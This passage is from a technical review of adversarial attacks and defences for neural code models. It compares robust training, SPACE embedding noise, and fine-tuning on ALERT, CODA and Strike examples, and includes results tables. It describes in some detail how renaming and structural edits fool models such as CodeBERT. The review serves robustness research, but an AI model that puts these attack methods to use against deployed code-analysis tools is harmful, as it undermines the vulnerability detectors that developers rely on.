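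The shortcut probably favours edits that apply to nearly every program. A batch may contain only a few `while` loops, so unrolling them can't raise the average loss much, even if it badly misleads the model on those few. Such a transformation might belong to the union but hardly ever be used in training. Counting how often each transformation was selected would show whether the model really trained on all eight.

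### Searching for bad edits beats adding random ones

Data augmentation with the same transformations had little effect on code2seq's F1 under attack, changing it by −1.2 to +0.7 points depending on the dataset. Robust training, which used the gradient to choose tokens, added 2.8 to 7.9 points. In the version of their paper presented at the software engineering conference SANER, Henkel, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2022) report that robust training beat augmentation in every evaluation they ran.

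So it is not enough for the training data to contain the right kinds of edit. However, the two training methods differ in more than the search. Henkel describes the augmented programs as fixed before training begins, so the model receives the same random edit of a program in every pass. Robust training fills the holes again in each pass, so some of its advantage could come from greater variety rather than harder examples.

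Before robust training, code2seq was generally more robust than seq2seq. But robust training helped seq2seq more, and the robustly trained seq2seq models performed best overall. In contrast, CARROT's tree-based ASTNN kept its lead over the LSTM against inserted code after training on renaming. A defender therefore can't choose a model by its initial robustness, or assume that all tree-based models respond to training in the same way.

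### From one edit to five

If a model has trained only on single edits, several edits at once might still defeat it. Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested this with sequences of five transformations. These are the results, in F1, for seq2seq on the Java part of CodeSearchNet, a collection of functions from open-source projects:

| Training | Clean | Five-step attack | Share of clean score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
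| Normal | 32.3 | 9.8 | 30% |
| Robust, one step | 37.8 | 29.7 | 79% |

Under attack, the normally trained model lost more than two thirds of its score, while the robustly trained one lost about a fifth. Robust training raised the score under attack by 19.9 points. It also raised the score on clean programs by 5.5 points, so about 14 points of the gain under attack come from a smaller drop and the rest from a better model.

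The higher clean score is unusual, since most of the defences described so far either lowered clean accuracy somewhat or left it roughly unchanged. The edited programs may also have acted as extra training data and reduced overfitting. It would help to know how much of this improvement longer training or other kinds of regularisation could achieve.

Calculating the exact transfer ratio from one-step to five-step attacks would require a model trained on five-step sequences, but the scores allow a rough lower limit. If such a model scored no more than 37.8 under attack, which is the robust model's clean score, its gain would be at most 28.0 points. One-step training gained 19.9 points, so the ratio would be at least 0.71. That is far higher than the ratios for CARROT's LSTM, although CARROT measured a harder kind of transfer, to a type of edit absent from training.

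The five-step attack tried only ten of the 32,768 possible sequences. When Ramakrishnan and colleagues tried 50, the robust model's score fell from 29.7 to 27.4. It was still far ahead of the normal model, but its score would probably keep falling with a longer search.

The attack also chooses which variable to rename at random, using the gradient only to pick the new name. A 2021 follow-up, *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs Using Optimized Obfuscations*, optimises both the location and the replacement. It reports a 52% improvement over an existing leading attack on seq2seq models, and better robustness when the stronger attack is used in training. The 29.7 is therefore best read as the score against one fairly limited attacker.

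### No transformation was held out

All eight transformations appear in both training and testing. The five-step test shows that protection extends to new combinations of these edits, which is useful because a real attacker would combine them. The test doesn't show whether protection extends to an edit outside the eight, such as turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop or swapping two independent statements. Risse and Böhme's leave-one-out test addresses this question, but similar edits remain in its training mixture.

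The eight transformations may also be similar to one another. Seven of them get their adversarial strength from the choice of one token, such as a parameter name, an unused variable or the text of a print statement. A model can resist these attacks by relying less on any single odd word, as code2vec probably did after training on renaming, so training against one of the seven should help against the other six. This would also explain why a sequence of five edits, which mostly amounts to five odd words, did only moderate damage to the robust model.

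UnrollWhiles is the only one of the eight transformations with no token to choose. An easy first check would be to train on the other seven and test on UnrollWhiles. This would work only on programs that contain `while` loops, and only if unrolling hurts the model's performance enough for an improvement to be measurable. A harder test would leave all three renamings, or both kinds of inserted statement, out of training. Each transformation already has its own sketches, so these tests would need new training runs but no new tools.

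### Other sources and other languages

Henkel and colleagues also tested the models on functions from sources not used in training. This code differs from the training code in naming habits and style, but nobody has altered it to fool the models. The robustly trained models did better on it than the normally trained ones.

This is a natural held-out test, and it suggests that robust training makes a model less dependent on patterns specific to one dataset. But robust training can also improve a model in general, as it did for seq2seq on CodeSearchNet Java, where the clean score rose by 5.5 points. If a robust model outscores a normally trained one by the same margin on familiar and unfamiliar code, it has not become better at adapting. Comparing each model's drop from familiar to unfamiliar code would separate the two effects.

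Henkel and colleagues trained seq2seq on Java and tested it on Python, and the reverse. Robust training neither clearly helped nor clearly hurt. The lack of a clear benefit isn't surprising, because moving to another language changes keywords, punctuation and token order all at once, while most of the eight transformations train a model to cope with one unexpected word.

### A broader union with a smaller gain

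Union training was much less effective in another study from the same year. In *Adversarial Robustness for Code*, Bielik and Vechev (2020) trained models to predict the types of expressions in JavaScript and TypeScript, such as whether a variable holds a number or a string.

Bielik and Vechev trained on several kinds of edit together. Some rename variables, object fields and properties. Others substitute one constant for another, or change the structure by adding unused expressions, extra parameters or conditional expressions. Some of these edits preserve only the label. For example, replacing 2 with 7 changes what a program does but not the type of the value. In their preprint, they also mention reordering independent statements as an edit their method allows, but they did not test it.

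They measure robustness as the percentage of predictions that stay correct under every edit in the search. The table gives the median of three training runs.

| Model | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, adversarial | Robustness, normal | Robustness, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 88.2 | 87.5 | 44.9 | 51.9 |
| DeepTyper | 88.4 | 87.1 | 52.4 | 55.1 |
| GCN | 82.6 | 81.9 | 49.1 | 49.3 |
| GNT | 89.3 | 88.3 | 47.4 | 50.0 |
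| GGNN | 86.7 | 86.1 | 52.1 | 57.9 |

DeepTyper is an LSTM with an added layer that connects variables of the same name. The last three models are graph neural networks, which pass information along the edges of a graph built from the syntax tree. Adversarial training improved robustness by 0.2 to 7.0 points and lowered accuracy by about a point. The GCN's 0.2-point gain is far smaller than the standard deviation across its training runs, which was 3.1 points.

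These gains look small beside seq2seq's 19.9 points, but the tests were not equally strict. Bielik and Vechev ran up to 1,300 search steps per program and counted a prediction as failed if any step produced a wrong type. Suppose each step independently had a one in a thousand chance of breaking a prediction. Then ten steps would break about 1% of predictions, and 1,300 steps would break about 73%. Real attempts are not independent, and Ramakrishnan and colleagues' ten sequences were also guided by the gradient, but a longer search still tends to make a defence look weaker.

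Absolute scores also depend on the set-up. In Bielik and Vechev's preprint, an LSTM that also took syntax-tree nodes as input had a robustness of 4.2% before adversarial training, compared with 44.9% for the LSTM in the published version, although the published version used a longer search. Adversarial training alone helped little in both versions, changing robustness by between −0.6 and +1.2 points in the preprint.

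According to Bielik and Vechev, this happens because these models use the whole program for every prediction, so one edit anywhere can affect all the predictions. They remove edges from the graph until each prediction depends on only a few relevant parts. For example, to predict the type that `parseInt` returns, a model only needs to know that the program calls a function of that name with two arguments. They also let the model abstain when it is unsure, and train several models in turn, each using the confident predictions of the earlier ones.

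With all of this and a final model that had to answer every time, the GGNN reached 67.0% robustness and 87.7% accuracy, both higher than with adversarial training alone. The GNT reached 62.3% robustness, but its accuracy was 2.7 points lower than with normal training.

Removing irrelevant parts of the graph could also protect against edits that were never in training. If a prediction no longer depends on some part of the program, an attacker can't change it by renaming a variable or rewriting a loop there. Bielik and Vechev didn't test this by holding out an edit from training. When their most cautious models did not abstain, a few predictions still failed, on programs containing code structures that neither the training data nor the edits had covered.

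## Perturbing identifier embeddings instead of source text: the SPACE experiments

Ramakrishnan and colleagues prepared their program sketches before training because rewriting programs while a model trains is slow. Li, Wu and Zhao (2022), in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Comprehension*, avoid rewriting altogether. Their method, SPACE (Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Embeddings), adds noise to the vectors that represent the names in a program. The model never trains on an inserted statement or a rewritten loop, so any protection it gains against those edits would have to transfer from training on the noisy name vectors.

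They applied SPACE while fine-tuning CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, a similar Transformer that also receives information about how data flows between variables.

### One perturbation per name

A Transformer's tokenizer may split a long name into several sub-words, each with its own embedding. Ordinary adversarial training on embeddings adds noise to all of them. If $\phi(x)$ is the matrix of embeddings for program $x$ and $\delta$ is a noise matrix of the same shape, the objective is

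$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_F \le \epsilon} J(\theta, \phi(x) + \delta, y) \right]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the data distribution and $\|\delta\|_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. The noise can take any value within the bound $\epsilon$, so a gradient can guide the search directly, without choosing among discrete rewrites.

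Li, Wu and Zhao see two problems with applying this to code. Noise on a keyword could change what the program does, and different noise on two uses of a variable would make them look like different variables. SPACE therefore perturbs only identifiers and gives every use of a name the same noise. For each batch of programs, it works as follows:

1. Find the identifiers and set the noise for each one to zero.
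2. Copy each identifier's noise to all the places where the name occurs, and run the model.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and save it. The same backward pass gives the gradient $g^i$ for the noise on identifier $i$.
4. Move each identifier's noise a fixed distance $\eta$ in the direction that raises the loss, and shrink it if it exceeds the bound:

$$\delta^i_{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\left( \delta^i_t + \eta \, \frac{g^i}{\|g^i\|_F} \right)$$

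5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been $K$ rounds, then update the weights with the average of the saved gradients.

With learning rate $\alpha$, the update in the last step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\alpha}{K} \sum_{t=0}^{K-1} \nabla_{\theta} J(\theta, \phi(x) + \delta_t, y)$$

SPACE thus trains on the input from every round, not only on the worst noise it finds. The experiments used $K = 3$ rounds. The first has no noise, so a third of each update comes from the original program, and training never uses the noise computed at the end of the third. Training on clean and perturbed inputs together may help protect the clean score, as it did when Yefet and colleagues trained code2vec.

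### How large the noise is

For defect detection, Li, Wu and Zhao set $\eta$ to 0.0005. The noise added to a name has length zero in the first round, 0.0005 in the second and at most 0.001 in the third. They give no value for $\epsilon$, but with steps this short it would limit the noise only if it were below 0.001.

That is tiny compared with the distance between two names' embeddings. Models of this type typically begin pre-training with 768 numbers per embedding, drawn with a standard deviation of 0.02, which puts two random tokens about 0.8 apart. If the reported settings are right, the noise is hundreds of times too small to turn `sum` into `flag`. SPACE makes the model less sensitive to slight changes in a name's embedding, but only a test can show whether that protects it against a completely different name.

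Adding noise to the embeddings of existing names also can't imitate every edit. Renaming changes the vectors at existing positions, at least if the new name has as many sub-words as the old one, but inserting a statement adds positions and shifts all the later tokens.

### Renaming attacks on defect detection

The first robustness test used GraphCodeBERT to detect defects in C functions. Li, Wu and Zhao call the dataset Defects4J, but the paper they cite for it introduced Devign, which Risse and Böhme also used. The table gives clean accuracy and the percentage of correctly classified functions on which each attack succeeded. MHM is the sampling attack described earlier. ALERT, a later renaming attack, looks for replacement names that seem natural in context.

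| Training | Clean accuracy | MHM succeeds | ALERT succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.1 | 55.2 | 77.0 |
| Augmentation with rewritten programs | 63.5 | 56.2 | 75.9 |
| Random noise on all tokens | 64.4 | 54.9 | 74.8 |
| Worst-case noise on all tokens | 64.5 | 52.4 | 73.5 |
| Random noise on identifiers | 65.1 | 50.3 | 69.5 |
| SPACE | 66.1 | 44.3 | 65.9 |

SPACE lowered the success rates of both attacks, MHM and ALERT, by about 11 percentage points, so training with tiny noise in the identifier embeddings also helped against real renaming. ALERT still succeeded on two thirds of the functions. Random noise on identifiers gave 45% of SPACE's improvement against MHM and 67% against ALERT. The search for harmful noise therefore mattered less than the search in the experiments by Ramakrishnan and colleagues, where random edits barely helped.

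Noise on identifiers also worked better than noise on all tokens, but the amount of noise may have differed. In the all-token version, a step of length $\eta$ covers the whole program. SPACE takes a step of that length for each name, then copies it to every use of the name. In the array function from earlier, `total`, `prices`, `sum` and `i` occur 11 times, so after one step the combined noise on these names has length $\sqrt{11}\,\eta$, about 3.3 times that of the all-token step. If both versions used the same $\eta$, SPACE's advantage could come partly from stronger noise. Comparing them at the same total length would test whether the location of the noise matters apart from its strength.

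The results come from a single training run per setting. With 2,700 test functions, a clean accuracy near 65% has a standard error of about 0.9 points. The one-point gap between SPACE and random identifier noise could therefore easily be chance, though the differences under attack are larger.

### Three transformations at once

MHM and ALERT need class probabilities, which code search and question answering don't provide. For these tasks, Li, Wu and Zhao built fixed test sets by combining the "top-three effective code transformations" from the study by Ramakrishnan and colleagues. They don't name the three, and readers can't infer them from that study because its ranking depends on the model and the attacker. At least one must be a renaming, because Li, Wu and Zhao mention changing the same names in the questions and answers. There could be more than one, since three of the eight candidates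 are renamings.

The table shows the scores on the edited programs, with the drop from the clean score in brackets. Code search uses mean reciprocal rank, averaged over six programming languages, and question answering uses BLEU.

| Task and model | Ordinary training | Worst-case noise on all tokens | SPACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code search, CodeBERT | 63.8 (−5.5) | 64.7 (−4.8) | 68.3 (−1.9) |
| Code search, GraphCodeBERT | 64.7 (−6.6) | 67.1 (−4.4) | 70.3 (−2.1) |
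| Python questions, GraphCodeBERT | 32.40 (−3.55) | 33.32 (−3.25) | 34.91 (−2.12) |
| Java questions, GraphCodeBERT | 30.12 (−3.10) | 31.21 (−2.63) | 32.86 (−1.25) |

On code search, SPACE raised CodeBERT's score on edited programs by 4.5 points. Its score on unedited programs rose by 0.9 points, and the other 3.6 points came from a smaller drop in score when programs were edited. GraphCodeBERT's score rose by 5.6 points on edited programs and 1.1 points on unedited ones.

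Li, Wu and Zhao describe the benefit of all-token noise as "typically less than 0.5%". This fits the question answering results, where training with the noise reduced the drop in BLEU by 0.3 to 0.5 points. In code search, however, it reduced the drop in search performance by an average of 0.7 points for CodeBERT and 2.2 for GraphCodeBERT, and by less than 0.5 in only two of the 12 combinations of model and language. SPACE still did clearly better than all-token noise, but by a smaller margin than the description suggests.

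The test edits didn't depend on any particular model, so reusing them doesn't favor the trained models as a fixed set of attacks on the original model would. But the test is milder than one that searches for each trained model's remaining weaknesses.

### Why the gain can't be assigned to an attack family

Li, Wu and Zhao report scores only for renaming and the other edits combined. Suppose renaming caused 4.0 points of CodeBERT's 5.5-point drop on code search, and the other edits caused 1.5. SPACE might have removed 3.6 points of the drop from renaming and none of the rest, leaving 0.4 + 1.5 = 1.9 points. Or it might have removed about 65% of each, leaving 1.4 + 0.5 = 1.9 points. The published score would be the same, although there is no transfer to the other edits in the first case and a lot in the second.

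If the effects of the edits add up, transfer is certain only if the other edits caused more than 1.9 points of the original drop. Earlier tests by Li, Qi and colleagues on small Transformers allow a very rough estimate of their share. Renaming lowered Java search scores by 42%, and inserting or deleting statements lowered them by 27%. Splitting CodeBERT's 5.5-point drop in that ratio attributes 2.1 points to the other edits, which is close to the drop that remained after SPACE. So the result is about what we would expect if SPACE removed nearly all the renaming damage and nothing else. But the earlier tests used different models and edits, and it would be surprising if such small noise removed nearly all the renaming damage.

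A transfer ratio also can't be calculated, because no model was trained directly on the other edits. The survey *Robustness, Security, Privacy, Explainability, Efficiency, and Usability of Large Language Models* (2024) describes SPACE as a defence against variable renaming, the only edit the separate tests cover.

### Less reliance on names, or a better model in general?

If SPACE does help against other edits, it may be because the model relies less on exact names. Many edits other than renaming introduce new names too, which is probably also why training on renaming helped code2vec against dead code.

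The other explanation is that embedding noise is a general regulariser, a change to training that reduces overfitting. The clean scores support this, since SPACE raised accuracy on defect detection by 3.9 points for CodeBERT and 2.1 for GraphCodeBERT. Giving up a useful cue should not raise clean accuracy, and in the two-cue example it lowered clean accuracy by 15 points. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving vulnerability type prediction and line-level detection*, also perturb identifier embeddings, with more noise on the names that receive more of the model's attention. Adding this to CodeT5, another pre-trained code model, raised its F1 for predicting the type of a vulnerability from 62.5 to 74.8. Those scores are for ordinary programs, so they are not direct evidence about attacks.

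A regulariser might protect against structural rewrites if their effect inside the network resembles small noise. *Coca* (2024), a system for training and explaining vulnerability detectors, relies on a similar assumption that rewrites which leave the prediction unchanged can be approximately mapped to perturbations in embedding space. But Coca trains on actual rewritten programs, so it doesn't test whether noise could replace them.

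The results of the renaming attacks fit the first explanation better. Random noise on all tokens uses as many passes per batch as SPACE, yet it lowered MHM's success by only 0.3 points and ALERT's by 2.2. If any kind of noise were enough, random noise should have helped more, unless it was too weak. Both explanations may be partly right, with regularisation raising the clean score and reduced sensitivity to names providing most of the robustness to renaming.

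### A later test against CODA

Han, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models*, tested SPACE again on CodeBERT. They used three attacks: MHM, ALERT and CODA, which they describe as targeting structure, although it also renames identifiers. Their own defence, ENBECOME, makes 100 copies of a program, randomly changes characters in most of the names, and takes a majority vote of the model's predictions. The table gives attack success in per cent.

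| Task and attack | No defence | SPACE | Reduction by SPACE | ENBECOME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects, MHM | 36.1 | 23.4 | 35% | 8.8 |
| Defects, ALERT | 46.8 | 29.9 | 36% | 8.7 |
| Defects, CODA | 44.4 | 28.6 | 35% | 11.7 |
| Clones, MHM | 8.7 | 5.8 | 34% | 1.0 |
| Clones, ALERT | 17.7 | 10.6 | 40% | 1.4 |
| Clones, CODA | 38.1 | 21.0 | 45% | 1.7 |

SPACE reduced CODA's success by roughly the same proportion as that of rename-only attacks, or more. This may not show transfer to structural edits, because ENBECOME, which changes only names, nearly eliminated CODA's success on clone detection. CODA's examples therefore probably depend heavily on the names it chose, and SPACE may have helped only with those. It is also unclear whether Han and colleagues ran the attacks afresh on each trained model.

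RoPGen, a defence that trains on programs rewritten in different coding styles, beat SPACE against all three attacks on both tasks. Against CODA, it cut attack success to 23.3% on defect detection and 10.5% on clone detection. But it needed about 141,000 seconds of additional training for defect detection, compared with 2,240 for SPACE. SPACE may still be the better choice for a defender with limited computing power, even if it turns out to protect only against name changes.

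### How to separate the two explanations

A direct test would train CodeBERT with SPACE and apply one edit at a time, including edits that introduce no names. The two explanations predict different results:

| Test edit | If SPACE only reduces reliance on names | If SPACE is a general regulariser |
|---|---|---|
| Insert `int offset = 0;` | Smaller drop | Smaller drop |
| Insert `if (false) { }` | No change | Smaller drop |
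| Swap two independent statements | No change | Smaller drop |

Loop conversion would be a poor choice for code search because it probably does too little damage there. Adding several empty branches at the start of the program would probably work better, as long as they don't push the rest of the code past the input limit.

A second model could train with noise of the same total length on keywords and operators instead of names. If it resisted the empty branches as well as the SPACE model did, regularisation would be the more likely explanation. Both models would need several training runs. A third model, trained on the inserted branches, would provide the denominator still needed for a transfer ratio.

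*Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations* (2026) covers equivalent loops, reversed branches, different ways of incrementing a number, and renamed variables, and tests its method on several of these. It trains the model on the rewritten programs so that equivalent programs get similar embeddings. Testing a SPACE-trained model on the same edits, one type at a time, would show how much of the protection from training on rewritten programs can also come from adding noise to identifier embeddings.

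## Fine-tuning on renaming-only and mixed attacks: ALERT, CODA and Strike

SPACE trains a model on noisy embeddings rather than rewritten programs. ALERT, CODA and Strike produce rewritten programs that a defender can add to a pre-trained model's fine-tuning data. ALERT only renames variables, while CODA and Strike change both names and structure. Comparing models trained on each should help show whether a mixture of edits protects better than renaming alone.

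### ALERT: renaming with natural names

In *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) objected to the names that the random-sampling attack MHM puts into programs. In one of their examples, MHM renames `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler` in a function with one line of code. Their attack, ALERT, fools the same model by changing `buffer` to `queue`, which a programmer might have written.

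To find such names, ALERT hides parts of a variable's name and has CodeBERT or GraphCodeBERT predict them from the surrounding code. It keeps the 30 candidates whose embeddings are closest to that of the original name. It then ranks the variables by how much the attacked model relies on them. Let $M(c)[y]$ be the probability that the model gives to the correct class $y$ for program $c$, and $c_{-i}$ the same program with token $i$ marked as unknown. The importance of variable $v$, which occurs at the positions in $P_v$, is

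$$I(v) = \sum_{i \in P_v} \big( M(c)[y] - M(c_{-i})[y] \big)$$

ALERT starts with the most important variable, tries every candidate name and keeps the one that lowers the probability most. It repeats this with each next variable until the model is wrong or no variables remain. If this fails, a genetic algorithm recombines the replacements and changes some at random.

For the defence, Yang and colleagues attacked the programs in the training set and kept at most one example from each. If the attack failed, they kept the version that had lowered the model's confidence most. They then fine-tuned the models on these examples and the original programs.

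They then tested the models on examples from ALERT and MHM. They had restricted MHM to ALERT's pool of natural names, so the two attacks differed only in how they searched that pool. The table gives the percentage of examples that the fine-tuned models classified correctly.

| Task | CodeBERT, MHM | CodeBERT, ALERT | GraphCodeBERT, MHM | GraphCodeBERT, ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection | 80.5 | 88.1 | 80.8 | 89.0 |
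| Clone detection | 59.3 | 87.3 | 48.3 | 91.7 |
| Identifying the author | 63.9 | 87.4 | 98.7 | 96.2 |
| Average | 67.9 | 87.6 | 75.9 | 92.3 |

The original models would score zero in every cell, because each example is a successful attack on them. Training on ALERT therefore helped a lot against MHM, but usually less than against ALERT itself. On clone detection, GraphCodeBERT scored 43 points lower on MHM's examples than on ALERT's, even though both attacks used the same pool of names. One possible reason is that ALERT renames fewer variables, so its training examples are less heavily edited.

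Some of these percentages rest on few examples. MHM fooled GraphCodeBERT on 3.42% of the clone pairs, or at most about 130 pairs. The author task had 132 test files, so the 98.7% in the table is not good evidence that transfer was complete.

Calculating a transfer ratio would also require a model trained on MHM's examples, which this experiment lacks. CARROT, unlike ALERT, attacked each trained model again, and found that training on MHM's examples gave about half as much protection against another renaming attack as training on that attack's own examples. ALERT's figures look better, but its fixed test examples may explain some of the difference.

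### CODA: edits guided by a program of another class

*Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* (Tian, Chen and Jin, 2023) presents CODA, an attack that uses other programs to decide which edits to try. For each program it attacks, CODA looks for reference programs with similar code that the model assigns to a different class. The few differences between the program and its references are likely to include whatever the model uses to tell the classes apart. CODA then changes the program's structure and names to make it more like the references, in ways that should preserve its behaviour.

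Suppose a detector labels the array function from earlier safe, but labels a similar function with a `while` loop and a variable named `len` vulnerable. CODA could change the array function's loop to a `while` loop and rename one of its variables to `len`. If the prediction changes, the detector was relying on the loop type, the variable name, or both.

Tian and colleagues report that, on average across 15 models, CODA revealed 88.05% more faults than CARROT and 72.51% more than ALERT. They also report that fine-tuning on CODA's examples made models more robust.

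This way of choosing edits could help protection transfer to other kinds of rewrite. Each training example keeps its correct label but contains features that the model associates with the wrong class, so fine-tuning should weaken the model's reliance on those features, whether they are names or structures. However, tests by Han and colleagues suggested that CODA's success depends heavily on the names it chooses.

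### How Strike builds an example

Duan, Lin and colleagues introduced Strike in September 2026, in *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models*. It uses a large language model, OpenChat-3.5, to write structural edits that fit the surrounding code. It works in four steps:

1. Insert one to four lines of dead code into a block. The new lines may read existing variables but must not change them, call outside functions or print anything.
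2. Replace loops or branches with equivalent forms.
3. Reorder statements that do not depend on each other.
4. Rename variables and functions.

The first three steps make up the structural stage. In each of them, the language model writes ten versions of every suitable block. Strike discards those that do not parse, keeps the five closest to the original block, and searches for a harmful combination. It judges each candidate by the score

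$$A(x) = \begin{cases} p_M(y \mid x) & \text{for classification} \\ \text{BLEU-4}(M(x), s) & \text{for summarisation} \end{cases}$$

where $p_M(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the correct class and $s$ is the reference summary. A lower score means a stronger attack.

In the renaming stage, Strike samples 256 other programs and takes names from the 32 least similar to the attacked program. For each existing name, it considers the 30 new names closest in spelling or meaning, and greedily applies the most harmful replacements.

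The array function might end up like this, in an invented example:

```java
int total(int[] costs) {
    boolean isEmpty = costs.length == 0;
    int sum = 0;
    int i = 0;
    while (i < costs.length) {
        sum += costs[i];
        i++;
    }
    return sum;
}
```

Strike added the unused variable `isEmpty`, converted the loop, moved a declaration and renamed `prices`. Most examples will have fewer edits, because Strike stops as soon as the model is wrong.

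Duan and colleagues also tested the structural and renaming stages separately. Averaged over three tasks, the full attack succeeded on 77.0% of inputs for CodeBERT, the structural stage alone on 28.9% and renaming alone on 63.0%. Since renaming comes last, about 38% of the successful examples for CodeBERT must contain no renaming. The same calculation gives about 45% for CodeGPT and 58% for CodeT5. A defender who trains on Strike therefore gets many purely structural examples as well as examples that combine structural edits with renaming.

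### Five training attacks and a split test set

Duan and colleagues compared Strike with CODA and three renaming attacks: ALERT, BeamAttack and ITGen. BeamAttack, by Du and colleagues, searches several partly renamed versions of a program at once and chooses which names to change based partly on the type of statement they appear in. ITGen, which Huang, Sun and Yan (2025) introduced in *Iterative Generation of Adversarial Example for Deep Code Models*, uses the results of failed attempts to choose the next one.

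The defence experiment divides each task's test set into two separate parts, $S_1$ and $S_2$:

1. Run one attack on every program in $S_1$. Keep a successful example, or the most harmful attempt if none succeeds.
2. Add these examples to the original training data and fine-tune the model.
3. Run all the attacks on $S_2$ and keep only the successful examples.
4. Score every fine-tuned model on these fixed sets.

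Each input in $S_1$ supplies one example regardless of the attack, so every model gets the same amount of extra data, unlike in most of CARROT's joint training. Duan and colleagues ran each experiment three times and report averages.

Strike fine-tuned CodeBERT, CodeGPT and CodeT5, which all date from 2020 or 2021. It also attacked two newer models, StarCoderBase-1B and Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, but didn't include them in the defence experiments. The attack succeeded on 99.96% of the vulnerability examples that Qwen had originally classified correctly.

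### Clone detection

The table gives the percentage of adversarial examples that each model classified correctly, with CodeGPT first and CodeT5 second. The columns show the attack used in testing.

| Trained on | Strike (mixed) | CODA (mixed) | ITGen (renaming) | BeamAttack (renaming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | 89.8 / 92.2 | 93.6 / 90.9 | 95.9 / 94.2 | 91.7 / 89.1 |
| CODA | 85.1 / 85.0 | 82.5 / 89.8 | 85.9 / 85.6 | 70.3 / 83.7 |
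| ITGen | 71.1 / 79.2 | 72.7 / 70.8 | 69.7 / 93.4 | 70.2 / 95.7 |
| BeamAttack | 75.2 / 82.7 | 75.3 / 88.7 | 81.0 / 97.1 | 71.7 / 90.3 |
| ALERT | 71.0 / 77.1 | 65.9 / 69.1 | 83.5 / 89.9 | 68.3 / 91.2 |

Strike training gave high scores against every attack. It also preserved accuracy on ordinary programs, at 97.6% for CodeGPT and 97.3% for CodeT5.

CodeT5 models generally did better on examples from the family of attacks they were trained on. The three models trained on renaming averaged 93.5% on ITGen's examples and 92.4% on BeamAttack's, compared with 85.6% and 83.7% for the model trained on CODA. On Strike's examples, the CODA-trained model did better, scoring 85.0% compared with an average of 79.7% for the three renaming models.

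Robustness clearly carried over between two renaming attacks, BeamAttack and ITGen. With CodeT5, training on ITGen scored 95.7% against BeamAttack's examples, ahead of training on BeamAttack itself (90.3%) or on Strike (89.1%). Training on BeamAttack scored highest against ITGen's examples, at 97.1%. Duan and colleagues note that for some attacks other than Strike, the best defense is training on the attack's own examples, but with CodeT5 this was not true of BeamAttack or ITGen.

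CodeGPT's results are less orderly. After ITGen training it scored 69.7% on ITGen's own examples, the lowest score in that column, so the differences between rows can't all be due to the families involved. Some attacks may produce poor training examples for a particular model, or fine-tuning results may vary too much for three runs to average out.

The better renaming attack to train on also depends on the model. Against Strike's examples, CodeBERT scored 82.8% after ITGen training and 67.3% after BeamAttack training. With CodeGPT and CodeT5, BeamAttack training was ahead by about four points.

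Small differences in the BeamAttack column don't deserve much weight. That attack originally fooled CodeGPT on only 9.62% of clone pairs. If $S_2$ is half of the 4,000 test pairs, it contains about 190 successful examples, so a score near 70% has a standard error of more than three points. CodeGPT's scores after CODA, ITGen, BeamAttack and ALERT training lie within 3.4 points of each other.

### Vulnerability detection

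ITGen and BeamAttack are missing from this comparison because their released code couldn't be applied to the dataset. The next table again gives accuracy on the adversarial examples for CodeGPT and then CodeT5.

| Trained on | Strike | CODA | ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | 72.1 / 68.8 | 62.8 / 60.7 | 68.9 / 65.7 |
| CODA | 62.2 / 45.8 | 58.9 / 53.3 | 67.7 / 48.1 |
| ALERT | 58.5 / 46.6 | 53.0 / 40.8 | 58.1 / 58.9 |

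Strike training has the highest score in every cell. With CodeBERT included, its average on Strike's examples is 68.6%, compared with 55.4% for CODA training and 50.8% for ALERT training.

Random guessing would get about half of Strike's examples right, because the detector chooses between two answers and the programs that Strike attacked were split almost evenly between vulnerable and safe. Strike succeeded on nearly all of both. After ALERT training, the detectors did no better than chance on average, so training on renaming gave them no useful protection against Strike. CODA training did only slightly better, and CodeT5 scored below 50% after it on the examples of two of the three attacks.

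Strike's own result is better than chance but not impressive, because the original models correctly classified the unedited versions of all these programs.

### Smaller gains in summarisation

CODA needs class labels, so it can't be used for summarisation. Fine-tuned CodeGPT and CodeT5 models scored about 20 on ordinary programs in BLEU-4, a version of BLEU that counts sequences of up to four words.

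| Trained on | Strike | BeamAttack | ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | 9.9 / 12.3 | 12.1 / 14.8 | 12.4 / 14.4 |
| BeamAttack | 9.5 / 10.7 | 11.7 / 13.9 | 13.6 / 13.1 |
| ALERT | 9.5 / 10.9 | 12.0 / 14.2 | 12.7 / 13.9 |

Strike training gives the best score in five of the six columns of paired scores, but never by more than 1.5 points. With CodeGPT, it gives the worst score against ALERT. Averaged over all three models, ALERT training gives the worst score against ALERT's own examples, at 12.9, compared with 13.6 for each of the other two.

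The choice of fine-tuning attack seems to have mattered very little here. All the test examples started with a BLEU-4 score of zero, which usually means the generated summary shared no four-word sequence with the reference. After retraining, a small change in wording could restore one such sequence and raise the score. Fine-tuning on ordinary programs might therefore have produced much of the same improvement.

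### Testing only on past successes

Duan and colleagues point out that their scores apply to fixed sets of successful attacks and do not measure robustness over the whole test distribution. This limitation affects what the results show about transfer.

For vulnerability detection, the transfer ratio from ALERT to Strike depends on the baseline. With the original model's score of zero as the baseline, the ratio is 50.8/68.6, or 0.74, which suggests that training against renaming gives most of the available protection. But nobody measured how many examples a retrained model would get right by guessing. If it would get half of them right, the ratio falls to 0.8/18.6, or about 0.04, which suggests that it gives almost none.

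A control model fine-tuned on the original training data plus the unedited programs from $S_1$ would supply that baseline.

This test can't detect negative transfer. It includes only edited programs that the original model got wrong, so the original model scores zero and no fine-tuned model can score lower. A fine-tuned model might fail on many edited programs that the original handled correctly without lowering its score. Testing on every edited version from $S_2$, including the failed attacks, would reveal these failures.

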